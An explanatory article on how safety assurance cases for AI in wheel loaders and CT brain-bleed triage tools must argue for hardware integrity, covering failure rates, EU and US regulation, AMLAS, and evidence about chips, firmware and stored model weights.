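# Hardware integrity in assurance cases for AI in heavy machinery and medical diagnosis

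## What AI does in machines and clinics, and what an assurance case is

Manufacturers build artificial intelligence (AI) into equipment that can injure people when it goes wrong. Image-recognition models detect people and obstacles around loaders and tractors, and some of these systems can apply the brakes. In hospitals, similar models search medical scans for signs of disease and alert a doctor. Someone has to show that such a system is safe enough to use, and an assurance case is the argument for this, together with its evidence. The argument depends on hardware, because a model that detected people reliably in trials will do so on a building site only if the chips there give the same results. Hardware integrity means that the chips, memory and low-level software are what the manufacturer takes them to be and that they compute correctly.

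### From sensor to action

Two invented systems illustrate the problem. The first is a wheel loader, a machine that moves earth and gravel with a large front bucket. This one brakes when its cameras detect a person. The second is a hospital tool that examines computed tomography (CT) scans of the head and moves those with suspected bleeding to the front of the queue for the radiologist, the doctor who interprets them. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) divides the work of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and these steps apply to both examples.

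| Step | Wheel loader (illustration) | CT tool (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Rear cameras film the ground behind the machine | The hospital's scanner images the head and sends the scan over the network |
| Understand | A chip in the machine runs the model, which marks any people in the image | A server runs the model, which scores the scan for signs of bleeding |
| Decide | Control software compares the person's distance with the loader's speed | Software compares the score with a threshold |
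| Act | The brakes stop the loader | The scan moves up the queue and a radiologist reads it |

The loader carries out all four steps by itself and has to do so quickly. Reversing at 10 km/h, it covers 28 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so the driver may have no time to correct a mistake. If the loader's computer detects a fault in itself, the loader can simply stop. Engineers call this a safe state, because a stationary loader won't run anyone over.

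The CT tool only informs a clinician, who has minutes to catch an error before the patient comes to harm. But it has no equivalent of stopping a machine, because if the tool shuts down, the patient is still bleeding and the scan waits its ordinary turn. That may be tolerable in a hospital that managed well before it bought the tool, provided the staff know the tool is off.

### What current systems may decide

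The closest real match to the loader comes from Caterpillar, the American machinery maker. In May 2025, Caterpillar (2025) announced an option for its medium wheel loaders that used radar and a smart camera to warn the driver, and that could keep a stationary loader from starting to reverse. In March 2026, Caterpillar (2026) presented a system that can take control of a moving loader through automatic emergency braking. According to Caterpillar's *Collision Mitigation System for Medium Wheel Loaders*, the brakes engage if the machine is reversing towards a likely collision and the operator fails to react. Control returns to the operator once the danger zone is clear. The company still describes both systems as operator assistance.

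Other makers had introduced automatic braking on their loaders earlier. Liebherr (2021) added a function that slows the machine to a standstill when its person detection raises a warning. SAE International's *Volvo CE collision mitigation for wheel loaders* (2023) describes Volvo's system, which brakes only when the loader is reversing at 3 to 15 km/h.

Deere's driverless tractor gives the model more authority, since there is no operator to react. Six pairs of stereo cameras cover all directions, and a neural network sorts every pixel of their images into classes such as ground, sky or tree. A Deere executive quoted in BigDATAwire (2022) said this takes about 100 milliseconds on an Nvidia graphics chip. The tractor then either continues or stops. To stop it, the video processing unit sends a request over the machine's internal network, and the tractor's own controls carry it out, according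 to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (2023).

Medical AI is more widespread and usually has less power to act. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which the FDA cleared in August 2025, resembles the illustrated CT tool. It checks head scans for bleeding or a blocked large vessel and notifies a clinician. Notification takes 58 to 151 seconds in total, according to the clearance document (FDA, 2025). Under the US rule for such software, reproduced by FindLaw, the tool may not remove any case from the reading queue, and the ordinary standard of care remains the default for every patient.

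Singapore General Hospital has used a similar tool, iScreen, in its routine work since January 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中央医院借助AI工具 六分钟识别脑出血患者*. The tool takes about six minutes per scan and texts both the neuroradiologist and the attending doctor when it finds signs of bleeding. The share of bleeds that took more than an hour to report fell from 14.6% to 5%, according to The Straits Times' *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans*. The newspaper also gives the tool's sensitivity as 93.1% but wrongly describes the other 6.9% as false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that a test finds, so 6.9% is the share it misses. The hospital scans about 50 heads a day and finds bleeding in roughly a tenth of them. At that rate, the tool would miss about one bleed every three days, and a radiologist reading the queue in the normal way would have to find it.

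According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for AI that reports normal breast-screening exams in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. For the exams this AI calls normal, the chain from sensor to decision includes no people, as with the tractor.

### The compute platform

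The "understand" step in all these systems runs on a compute platform, which consists of the processors, accelerators, memory, firmware and configuration beneath the model. The processor is the general-purpose chip that runs the control software and moves data. The accelerator, such as the Nvidia graphics chip in Deere's tractor, is a chip that does many simple multiplications at once, which make up most of a neural network's computation. Memory holds the image, the model and the intermediate results during the calculation. Firmware is the low-level software that comes with the hardware, starts the chips and controls settings such as their speed.

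The model is stored on this platform as a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives good answers on its training examples. A network often has millions or even billions of them (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*). When the machine starts, the processor copies the weights from storage into memory. A fairly small model of 25 million weights, at eight bits each, takes up 200 million bits of memory. None of these bits corresponds to a rule such as "brake for people", so an engineer who read through them would not notice that a few had changed.

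The builder of the system seldom makes any of this hardware. A loader manufacturer buys its chips, but it chooses them and installs them in the machine. A maker of CT software may do neither. FDA's *Product Classification* lists the physical state of a triage tool as "software only". Brainomix runs on an off-the-shelf server, physical or virtual, in the hospital or in the cloud, and a triage tool from the Israeli company Aidoc that FDA (2026) cleared in May runs on a Linux server in the cloud. A virtual server is a share of a larger machine that behaves like a separate computer, so the software maker may not know which chips are running its software on a given day. Singapore's national imaging platform, on which iScreen runs, lets hospitals switch between AI models without tying themselves to particular hardware. Whoever argues for the safety of such a tool therefore has to account for computers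 that somebody else selects and maintains.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. McDermid and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. For Bloomfield and Rushby, a claim is a statement about a property of the system or its surroundings, evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments, and the argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Smaller claims support larger ones, and the smallest can be settled by measurement.

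Two more parts mark the limits of the argument. The context states where and how people will use the system. It matters because the same equipment can be safe in one place and dangerous in another: McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that works in a retirement home or in a factory, with different hazards in each. An assumption is something the argument takes as true without proving it. For the illustrated loader, with invented figures, one small piece of the case could read:

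- Claim: the reversing loader stops before it hits a person standing behind it.
- Context: daylight, dry and level ground, speeds up to 10 km/h.
- Argument: the model detects a standing person at 8 metres or more, and the loader comes to rest within 5 metres of the detection.
- Evidence: detection results on 40,000 recorded images, and 200 braking trials with a dummy.
- Assumption: the compute platform in every loader sold runs the tested model and gives the same results as the platform in the trials.

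The last line is easier to write than to support. A full case breaks it into many separate hardware assumptions, but even in this crude form, the rest of the case depends on it. If the memory in one loader has a fault, the results of the 200 trials are still accurate, but they no longer apply to that loader.

A fact or doubt of this kind, which breaks a step of the argument if it holds, is called a defeater. Many defeaters have nothing to do with hardware. Caterpillar warns that its system may miss people who are crouching or lying down, and that dusk, rain, snow or fog can impair the cameras. If the context line above did not mention daylight, dusk would defeat the claim, and whoever writes the case would have to collect evidence at dusk or narrow the context. Restricting use works well against dusk because a site supervisor can see that it is getting dark, but it is little help against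 a hardware defeater such as a changed weight in memory, which nobody on the site can see.

The medical evidence is open to the same doubt. In Brainomix's study of bleeding, the software processed 341 scans, 167 of which showed a bleed according to three experienced neuroradiologists. It found 161 of the bleeds (96.41%), missed six, and raised six false alarms among the 174 scans without bleeding. A hospital can accept six misses in 167 if a radiologist reads every scan anyway. But that rate describes the model as it ran on the study's computers. The summary that FDA published breaks the result down by age, sex, slice thickness and make of scanner, but not by server. Some of the scanner groups are also small. Only seven bleeds came from Siemens machines, and the software found six of them.

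Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to be indefeasible, which means roughly that no remaining credible doubt would overturn it. They also want people to look for ways to defeat the case before anyone relies on it. For hardware, that requires someone who knows what can go wrong both inside a chip and on a building site.

### How rarely a safety function may fail

A safety function is one whose failure can raise the risk of injury, such as the loader's braking for people. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how dependable such a function must be. For functions that work continuously or that the machine needs often, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures, which are those that leave the function unable to protect anyone. SIL 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, SIL 2 between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, SIL 3 between 10⁻⁸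 and 10⁻⁷, and SIL 4 between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. The level also governs how rigorously the developers must work, because design mistakes can't be measured as an hourly rate.

Testing alone can hardly demonstrate such low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb that if a system has run for n hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, the odds that it will run another n hours without one are about even. At the upper edge of SIL 2, which is one dangerous failure in a million hours, a hundred loaders would have to run continuously for nearly 14 months without such a failure to give the manufacturer even odds of another million hours without one. For airliners, where the target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a single test system would have to run for about 115,000 years.

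Aircraft makers can reach this level of confidence because they understand their designs. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if there is already good reason to think a system has no faults, n hours without failure can support confidence in about ten times as many. They doubt that this applies to systems with learned models, since nobody can explain in detail why such a model behaves as it does. They prefer to trust the model as little as possible and have a simpler system, a monitor channel, watch it and override its output if necessary. When an assurance case does rely on the model, it depends heavily on test results. The less well the model is understood, the more the case also depends on the hardware, because test results carry over to the field only if the computer there computes the same way as the test computer.

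### Safety and security

The faults described so far could all have been accidents. Engineers of critical systems use "safety" for protection against accidental harm and "security" for protection against adversaries. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses "safety" for concerns about harm a system may do to its environment and "security" for concerns about harm the environment may do to the system.

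A deliberate change to hardware concerns both security and safety. Suppose a stray particle of radiation flips a bit in the illustrated loader's memory, and the model stops recognising people in dark clothing. That is a hardware error, which belongs to safety. If somebody at a repair shop installs altered firmware with the same effect, that is a hardware compromise. It belongs to security because a person has attacked the machine, and to safety because the machine may now reverse into a worker and cause the same injuries as it would after the radiation error.

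Radiation strikes at random, so an engineer can estimate how often it will strike and compare that rate with the SIL bands. The engineer can't estimate a rate in the same way for the person in the repair shop, who can pick the bit that matters, alter every loader that comes in for service, and time the failure for a day when no one is testing. If safety engineers handle failure rates and a separate security team handles attacks, each group may assume the other has dealt with the altered chip.

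## What regulators require the case to show about hardware

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell machinery in the European Union (EU) will have to protect the machinery's safety-critical software and data against both accidental corruption and attack. This duty comes from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. The regulation covers the illustrated loader and machinery mounted on tractors, but not agricultural tractors themselves, such as Deere's, which have their own EU rules.

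The regulation requires the manufacturer to assess the machine's risks, meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III, and sign a declaration that it has demonstrated this. It doesn't require an assurance case, but one is a sensible way to organise the demonstration. Sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the annex determine most of what the case has to contain about hardware.

### Protection against corruption

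Section 1.1.9 specifically requires hardware protection, but only for components that transmit signals or data and give access to software the machine needs for compliance. On the loader, these would include the service port where a mechanic plugs in a laptop and the radio unit that receives updates. The manufacturer must show that these parts are adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption, and that the machine collects evidence when anyone intervenes in them, with or without permission.

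The accelerator that runs the model and the memory that holds its weights don't obviously fit this description, since one computes and the other stores. Another paragraph covers the weights indirectly, by requiring the manufacturer to identify the software and data critical for compliance and protect them, again against accidental or intentional corruption. The weights of a person-detection model are surely such data, so the manufacturer has to protect them against bit flips, whether from radiation or sabotage. A faulty multiplier in the accelerator can produce wrong results from correct weights, but it leaves the stored data intact, so the manufacturer has to look to section 1.2.1 for that fault.

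The machine must also be able to show at any time which software it needs for safe operation, and it must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. A version number on a screen would be weak evidence, because altered firmware could display the old number. The case therefore also needs to show why the machine's report can be trusted.

How much protection is "adequate" depends on the risk assessment. A certificate from an official European cybersecurity scheme can shorten the argument, because it creates a presumption that the machine meets sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. The presumption applies only to requirements the certificate covers, and tests of the loader's resistance to intruders may provide no evidence about random errors in its memory.

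### Faults and foreseeable attacks

Under section 1.2.1, a fault in the hardware or logic of the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. The section gives no permitted failure rate, and no manufacturer could prove compliance if it were read literally. However, where the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the annex's general principles require it only to come as close as possible. The annex also defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of injury, so a manufacturer could argue from failure rates such as the SIL bands.

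The section later requires protective devices to remain fully effective or give a stop command, which is a more practical test. If the vision computer in the illustrated loader crashes and the brakes come on, the loader passes. If a silent fault makes the computer report an empty yard while a worker is standing in it, the loader fails, because the device has neither remained effective nor given a stop command. The manufacturer has to show that something else would catch the error, because the faulty computer gives no sign of it.

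Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". A published attack is hard to call unforeseeable, so this duty is likely to grow over a machine's life as more attacks are published. It is less clear who counts as a third party. The annex includes people who maintain and repair a machine among its operators, so a mechanic who installs altered firmware might not be one. A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on this reading, because the same section requires it to prevent operators from changing settings or rules in hazardous ways, and section 1.1.9 requires evidence of illegitimate interventions whoever makes them.

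The control system must keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with some autonomy must also record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Authorities can request both records to check compliance. After an accident, the log could help establish which firmware the loader was running, provided that anyone who altered the firmware couldn't also alter the log.

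### When an outside assessor is compulsory

Manufacturers check their own compliance for most machinery, but for the categories in Part A of Annex I they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated to assess products. The notified body can examine a sample machine, audit the manufacturer's whole quality system or verify each unit. Part A includes safety components that rely on machine learning for a safety function and show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It also includes machines with such systems built in, but only those systems then require the notified body's assessment.

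It is unclear whether this covers the illustrated loader if its model finished training before sale and its weights stay fixed. The regulation defines 38 terms in Article 3 and nine more in Annex III, but not "self-evolving". If the term means any behaviour that came from training, a notified body must examine the loader's detection system.

If it means only models that go on changing in use, the outcome may depend on who sells the detector. Devices that detect people are in Part B of Annex I, where a manufacturer may assess itself if it follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives products built to it a legal presumption of conformity. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an August article from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, no harmonised standards on AI were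 yet available under the regulation. A supplier of AI-based detectors may therefore still need an outside examination by a notified body. But a loader manufacturer that builds the same detector, with the same model and chip, into its own machine could argue that it is selling a loader, which is on neither list, and assess everything itself.

### Why the AI Act now treats the two sectors differently

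The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for high-risk systems. Several of these duties are relevant to hardware, including those on robustness and resistance to attack. The Act originally listed both machinery and medical devices in Section A of its Annex I, where the high-risk duties apply directly, in addition to the product rules.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has separated them. Since 27 July 2026, machinery has been in Section B, where the high-risk duties do not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given by the legislators. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's technical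 requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

Medical devices stayed in Section A, and their direct high-risk duties begin on 2 August 2028. Until then, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not bind the maker of either illustrated system. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of its CT tool by that date can keep selling the same type without meeting these duties until it significantly changes the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that moves an unchanged model to a new kind of server will have to judge whether the move is a significant change.

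The doubt about "self-evolving" also affects whether the AI duties apply, because an AI safety component in a product counts as high-risk only if the product rules require third-party assessment. The omnibus also tightened the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely to assist the user do not qualify. Caterpillar calls its automatic braking "operator assistance", but that label alone is unlikely to exclude it. Braking to avoid a collision is plainly meant to reduce a risk, and the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people.

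### The dispute over the split

The legislators moved machinery because two sets of rules might overlap. DIGITALEUROPE, the digital industry's trade association, welcomed the end of double assessment in its press release *AI omnibus* (2026) and estimated that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in the first year. This is a lobby group's upper estimate and covers only compliance costs.

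Trade unions opposed the change. Their main argument, in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, is that AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards and human judgement, so a failure can kill. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, added that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication and that the change would open a "significant regulatory gap". In April 2026, 32 organisations objected similarly in an open letter. Critics could also cite TÜV AI.Lab's finding that 11 of 12 sectoral laws contained no requirements specific to AI. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) answered that this described the law before the change, and that the requirements would stay in force through a different channel.

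This dispute matters less for hardware than the unions' language suggests, because Sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 will bind machinery makers from January 2027 whatever the Commission does about AI. But the promise of equal protection depends on the delegated acts, and EUROGIP noted that their exact content would determine the real effect. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block such an act within two months. If the acts come late, makers of AI-equipped machinery could have no AI-specific duties after August 2028, when makers of medical devices will have them.

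The medical industry wanted the same treatment as machinery. The Commission had proposed this in December 2025, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's overview *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that AI devices would keep their high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. The industry association MedTech Europe reported that Parliament had supported a single set of rules, but that the Council's preference for parallel requirements won.

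The current requirements may change. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove duplicate requirements for medical AI and have the Commission write tailored rules, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the Council would follow. A manufacturer starting a case for a CT tool now should structure it so that the hardware argument still holds if the legal headings above it change.

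The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires the maker of medical software to state the minimum hardware, network characteristics and security measures needed to run it as intended. The regulation also requires devices with programmable electronics to have suitable means of reducing the risk from a single fault. If the maker of the illustrated CT tool stated only "64 GB of memory", the hospital would not know whether the memory needs ECC, the extra bits that correct some errors.

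### Medical devices in the United States

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023, covers the cybersecurity of medical devices. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. The CT tool on its networked server would almost certainly be one. Its maker must give FDA a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities after sale and maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. The maker must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components, including those from other companies.

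Section 524B requires the maker to list the software components in its product, such as an open-source image library, but not hardware such as the accelerator or the memory modules. Firmware in a device the maker sells as a complete unit belongs on the list because it is software. If a hospital installs the maker's software on its own server, the server's firmware isn't part of the product, and the assurance case has to account for it some other way.

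The recommendations in FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) have a wider scope than the statute. The document was issued on 3 February and replaced a version from June 2025. It is guidance, so a manufacturer may satisfy the law another way. It applies to devices with firmware or programmable logic (chips whose circuits the device manufacturer configures) even if they never connect to a network. FDA also treats hospital networks and update servers as part of the "medical device system", since an attack on any of them can compromise the device. On that view, the maker of the CT tool can't leave the server out of its security argument just because somebody else bought it.

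A medical device can get a flaw from a bought-in part. One of the agency's examples is SweynTooth, a family of flaws in software that chip makers supplied for their Bluetooth chips. These flaws raised safety concerns about many kinds of medical device at once.

Since an attack has no failure rate, FDA recommended in the 2023 version of its guidance that manufacturers rate the risk of attack by how easily someone could exploit a weakness. In the CT example, a server management port that anyone on the hospital network can reach would rate worse than a flaw that someone could exploit only by opening the case. That version also recommended that manufacturers consider threats from the supply chain, authenticate firmware, and close or restrict hardware test ports before delivery. The 2026 version still has headings for threat modelling, third-party software components, and the integrity of code,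 data and execution.

Binding quality rules cover part of the supply problem. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that includes controls on purchasing. These controls help when the manufacturer buys the computer, but much less when the hospital does.

In January 2025, FDA also issued a draft guidance on AI-enabled device software for comment. Anyone citing it in a case should first check whether FDA has replaced it with a final version.

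### Standards an assessor will use

The laws leave most of the technical detail to standards. The main ones for these two sectors are:

- IEC 61508, the source of the SILs, appeared in its second edition in 2010, and IEC later began a revision.
- ISO 13849, on the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades them from performance level a to e; ISO revised its main part in 2023.
- IEC 62443, on the security of industrial control systems, is a series; the parts on secure product development and on components date from 2018 and 2019.
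- ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, has been in its third edition since 2019.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI, is a technical report from 2024; work on a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, followed.

TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives guidance but sets no requirements, so an assessor can't certify a loader's detection model against it. IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 offer established methods for the chips and the braking electronics. Under the omnibus, machinery makers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards. The AI Act's standards are also late, and legislators postponed the high-risk duties to 2028 partly because of the delay.

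| | Heavy machinery (EU) | Medical devices (EU and US) |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental hardware faults | Must not lead to a hazardous situation | EU: reduce the risk from a single fault; US: risk management under the quality rules |
| Attacks | Withstand those that are reasonably foreseeable | EU: state the security measures needed; US: give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity |
| Information about the platform | Installed safety software and evidence of interventions | EU: minimum hardware; US: software bill of materials |
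| Outside review | Compulsory for "self-evolving" machine learning in safety functions | EU: notified body for most diagnostic software; US: FDA before sale for triage tools |
| AI Act high-risk duties | Through delegated acts, by 2 August 2028 | EU: directly, from 2 August 2028, unless the pending reform changes this; US: none |

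## Writing down what the case assumes about its hardware

The laws and standards leave manufacturers to work out the hardware argument themselves. A manufacturer looking for a ready-made method will probably find AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which a group at the University of York developed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the first version. Others have since applied it to systems as different as a wildfire alarm and a tool that recommends drug doses for sepsis. AMLAS covers the model thoroughly but the computer that runs it only briefly, which is common in safety arguments for machine learning.

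### What AMLAS covers and what it leaves out

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the six stages of AMLAS with a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. Engineers begin with the hazards of the whole car and derive what the detector has to achieve, such as finding a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. They translate this into a score the model must reach. Next they show that the training and test data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and they record how they trained and chose the model. They then verify the model on data its developers have not seen, and install it in the car. Each stage produces documents that fill in a prepared pattern of claims and evidence.

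Hardware appears in two of the stages, verification and deployment. The verification pattern includes a claim that the test platform is sufficiently representative of the platform in service. At deployment, engineers keep a log of assumptions, which should cover the hardware the model will run on. They also show that the system still meets its safety requirements if any of those assumptions don't hold. The computer in the example car matches the specification, but it needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, so the engineers rerun the verification tests on the car's own hardware.

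This procedure would catch a difference between two types of computer on the day of the test, but it would catch a memory fault in a loader's third year only if someone had recorded in the log that the memory must work and how to tell if it doesn't. AMLAS includes a claim that the operator will manage violated assumptions throughout the system's life, but the author of the log decides which assumptions to include. System-level testing and safety assessment are outside the method's scope, and redundancy and recovery belong to the wider system case. This division of labour is sensible because an expert on training data need not be an expert on chips, but it works only if the author of the wider case addresses the hardware.

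*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS case for SMIRK, a system that automatically brakes a car for pedestrians. Its developers produced all 34 documents that the method prescribes. They required the model to process at least 10 images per second, but only in a simulator, and the brakes were also simulated. They gave security low priority because it fell outside the automotive safety process they were following. These choices were reasonable for a research demonstrator, which the developers said must never run in a real vehicle. But a loader manufacturer that copied the case would also copy its assumptions that the computer never fails and that nobody attacks it.

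### Evidence about chips that someone else designed

In *Assurance Argument Elements for Off-the-Shelf, Complex Computational Hardware* (2020), Ashmore and Sharp of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory start from the chip instead. They write about systems-on-chip, which combine processors, accelerators and other circuits on one piece of silicon.

Aviation had already faced a milder form of the problem with multi-core processors. The cores share memory and connections, so programs can disturb each other and their timing becomes hard to predict. Aviation engineers respond by controlling the processor's configuration, tracing and reducing this interference, verifying the software on the processor itself, and adding protection outside it. Ashmore and Sharp argue that this is not enough for AI chips, because systems-on-chip are far more complex and the aviation guidance protects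 against chance events but not against attackers. Forsberg, Schwierz and Lundqvist also concluded that current avionics guidance can't cope with hardware-based machine learning. Ashmore and Sharp do keep aviation's principle of assuring a chip together with the software it will run, since they consider it practically impossible to assure a chip for every possible program.

They list 28 activities that produce evidence. Several concern configuration, because settings for power or memory can change how a chip behaves. Engineers should document and justify these settings, control changes to them and check them while the system runs. They should do the same for updates to microcode, the chip maker's instructions inside a processor that govern how it runs programs. Debug features need special care, since they expose low-level information and chip makers may develop them less rigorously.

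Engineers look for interference by studying the design for shared parts and then running the real software alongside "enemy processes", programs written to disturb it. An AI program can also interfere with itself. An accelerator splits a long sum among many circuits and rounds after each step, so the order of addition can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the chip adds the 1 first, because rounding removes it, and to 1 if the chip does the subtraction first. Such differences are normally tiny in a neural network, but they can move a score across a threshold if it was already close.

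Developers often build a model on one computer and install it on another that stores numbers less precisely. The most thorough check is to run all the training, test and verification data on the computer that will go into service. If that takes too long, engineers can use a carefully chosen sample. Ashmore and Sharp also recommend some testing of every chip, because manufacturing imperfections affect power use and timing. The test inputs should include ordinary images and what the model would receive from a broken camera or an attacker.

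The case needs separate evidence about timing when the chip helps control a vehicle. Most networks do the same work for every image, but some skip later layers for certain inputs, and numbers very close to zero can slow a processor. Logging can slow it too, especially if the chip records more when the scene is busy. Some chips contain a safety island, an isolated section that handles faults elsewhere on the chip. Buyers seldom get its full design, so engineers should induce failures in the rest of the chip and check whether the island responds.

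A hardware trojan, which is malicious circuitry added to a chip during design or manufacture, is harder to test for. No buyer has the complete control of the supply chain that would keep trojans out, so Ashmore and Sharp consider what a trojan could do. If it stops the chip, the system can react as it would to any hardware failure. If it produces wrong answers, the system needs a way to check them or some other protection in its design. If it leaks information, the designers may have to treat the chip as an untrusted black box. A second model on different hardware or a monitor channel built with conventional software can help expose wrong answers. But when software engineers tried to improve safety by having separate teams write the same program, the cost was high and the benefit was hard to measure.

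Together, the evidence has to give confidence that the hardware works in general, that it works in unlikely situations, that the system detects errors, and that information stays protected. Documenting and justifying the configuration contributes to all four. A chip's history of previous use provides only indirect support, which is awkward for buyers because a sales record is among the easiest evidence to get. Ashmore and Sharp warned against reading their list too favourably because many of the activities were not yet routine engineering practice.

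Two years later, *Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content* (Ashmore and Sharp, 2022) explained why no list of hardware requirements can be complete. Users can state what they want from a program, but the hardware has too many behaviours, down to the physics of its transistors, for anyone to write them all down. The paper therefore examines what developers expect of the hardware and how those expectations could be wrong. Sometimes the hardware can do what they expect but doesn't, often because of a setting they can correct. In other cases the hardware can't do it, and the developers have relied on an inaccurate manual or on experience with a different chip. The paper's example is an object recogniser on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Xavier, which has a graphics processor and two deep-learning accelerators. A developer might evaluate the model on the graphics processor although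 it will run on an accelerator in service.

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, uses medical diagnosis as one of the examples in its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. One objective is that hardware misbehaviour must not lead to incorrect outputs. Nobody could prove this as worded, so an engineer has to divide it into statements that a test or an inspection could disprove.

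### Seven assumptions and what would break them

Seven such statements cover most of what the two illustrated systems need from their compute platforms. The figures are invented.

| Assumption | Wheel loader (illustration) | CT tool (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts are genuine | The chips and memory in each vision computer match the approved parts list and come from authorised suppliers | Every server that runs the tool is an approved model with traceable parts |
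| Firmware and configuration are those assessed | At each start they match the assessed version, or the loader won't reverse | Before the tool accepts scans, the server shows approved firmware and active ECC |
| Stored weights are unchanged | A check of the weights in memory succeeds at each start and once a minute | The same check succeeds before each scan |
| Arithmetic is right or its errors are detected | Undetected errors that could hide a person occur less than once in 10 million hours | Undetected hardware errors change the priority of fewer than one scan in a million |
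| Results arrive on time | A result reaches the brake controller within 500 milliseconds of each image, or the brakes come on | Each scan has a score within five minutes, or staff receive a warning |
| Separate channels fail independently | No single fault disables both the vision computer and the computer that checks it | No single fault both suppresses an alert and keeps the scan out of the radiologist's normal queue |
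| Deployed hardware gives the same outputs as tested hardware | The installed computer makes the same detections as the trial computer on 1,000 reference images | The hospital's server puts the same scans above the threshold as the test server on 200 reference scans |

Purchase records, inspection of samples and, where a chip has one, a cryptographic identity can support the claim that parts are genuine. A recycled memory module with a false label would make that claim untrue. A trojan added at the real factory would pass all these checks, so the case also needs protection against wrong results from genuine parts.

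For firmware and configuration, the best evidence is attestation, in which a device produces a cryptographically signed report of the firmware and software it is running. The defeaters include an open debug port and altered firmware that can forge the report. An ordinary update can also defeat the assumption. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that system owners can't assume their assessed configuration will stay the same when a third party updates the AI model. The maker of the CT tool has a similar problem when a cloud provider updates its servers, and should either require notice of changes or have the tool check for them.

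Software can check the weights with a checksum, a short number calculated from all the stored bits. Engineers can test the check by flipping bits on purpose. The check has to examine the copy that the accelerator is using, because the file on disk may be intact while the copy in memory is not. The loader's check once a minute is too slow by itself, since the loader covers 167 metres in that time when reversing at 10 km/h, so it also needs ECC to deal with flips between checks. An attacker who could replace both the weights and the stored checksum would defeat the check, so the manufacturer should digitally sign the released weights.

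The arithmetic assumption requires failure rates and diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous hardware failures that built-in checks detect. If an accelerator makes one dangerous error per million hours and the checks detect 99% of them, one error goes undetected per 100 million hours. The main defeater would be field measurements showing that silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error, is more frequent than the case allows. A deliberate attack would also defeat the assumption, because the calculation covers only accidental errors.

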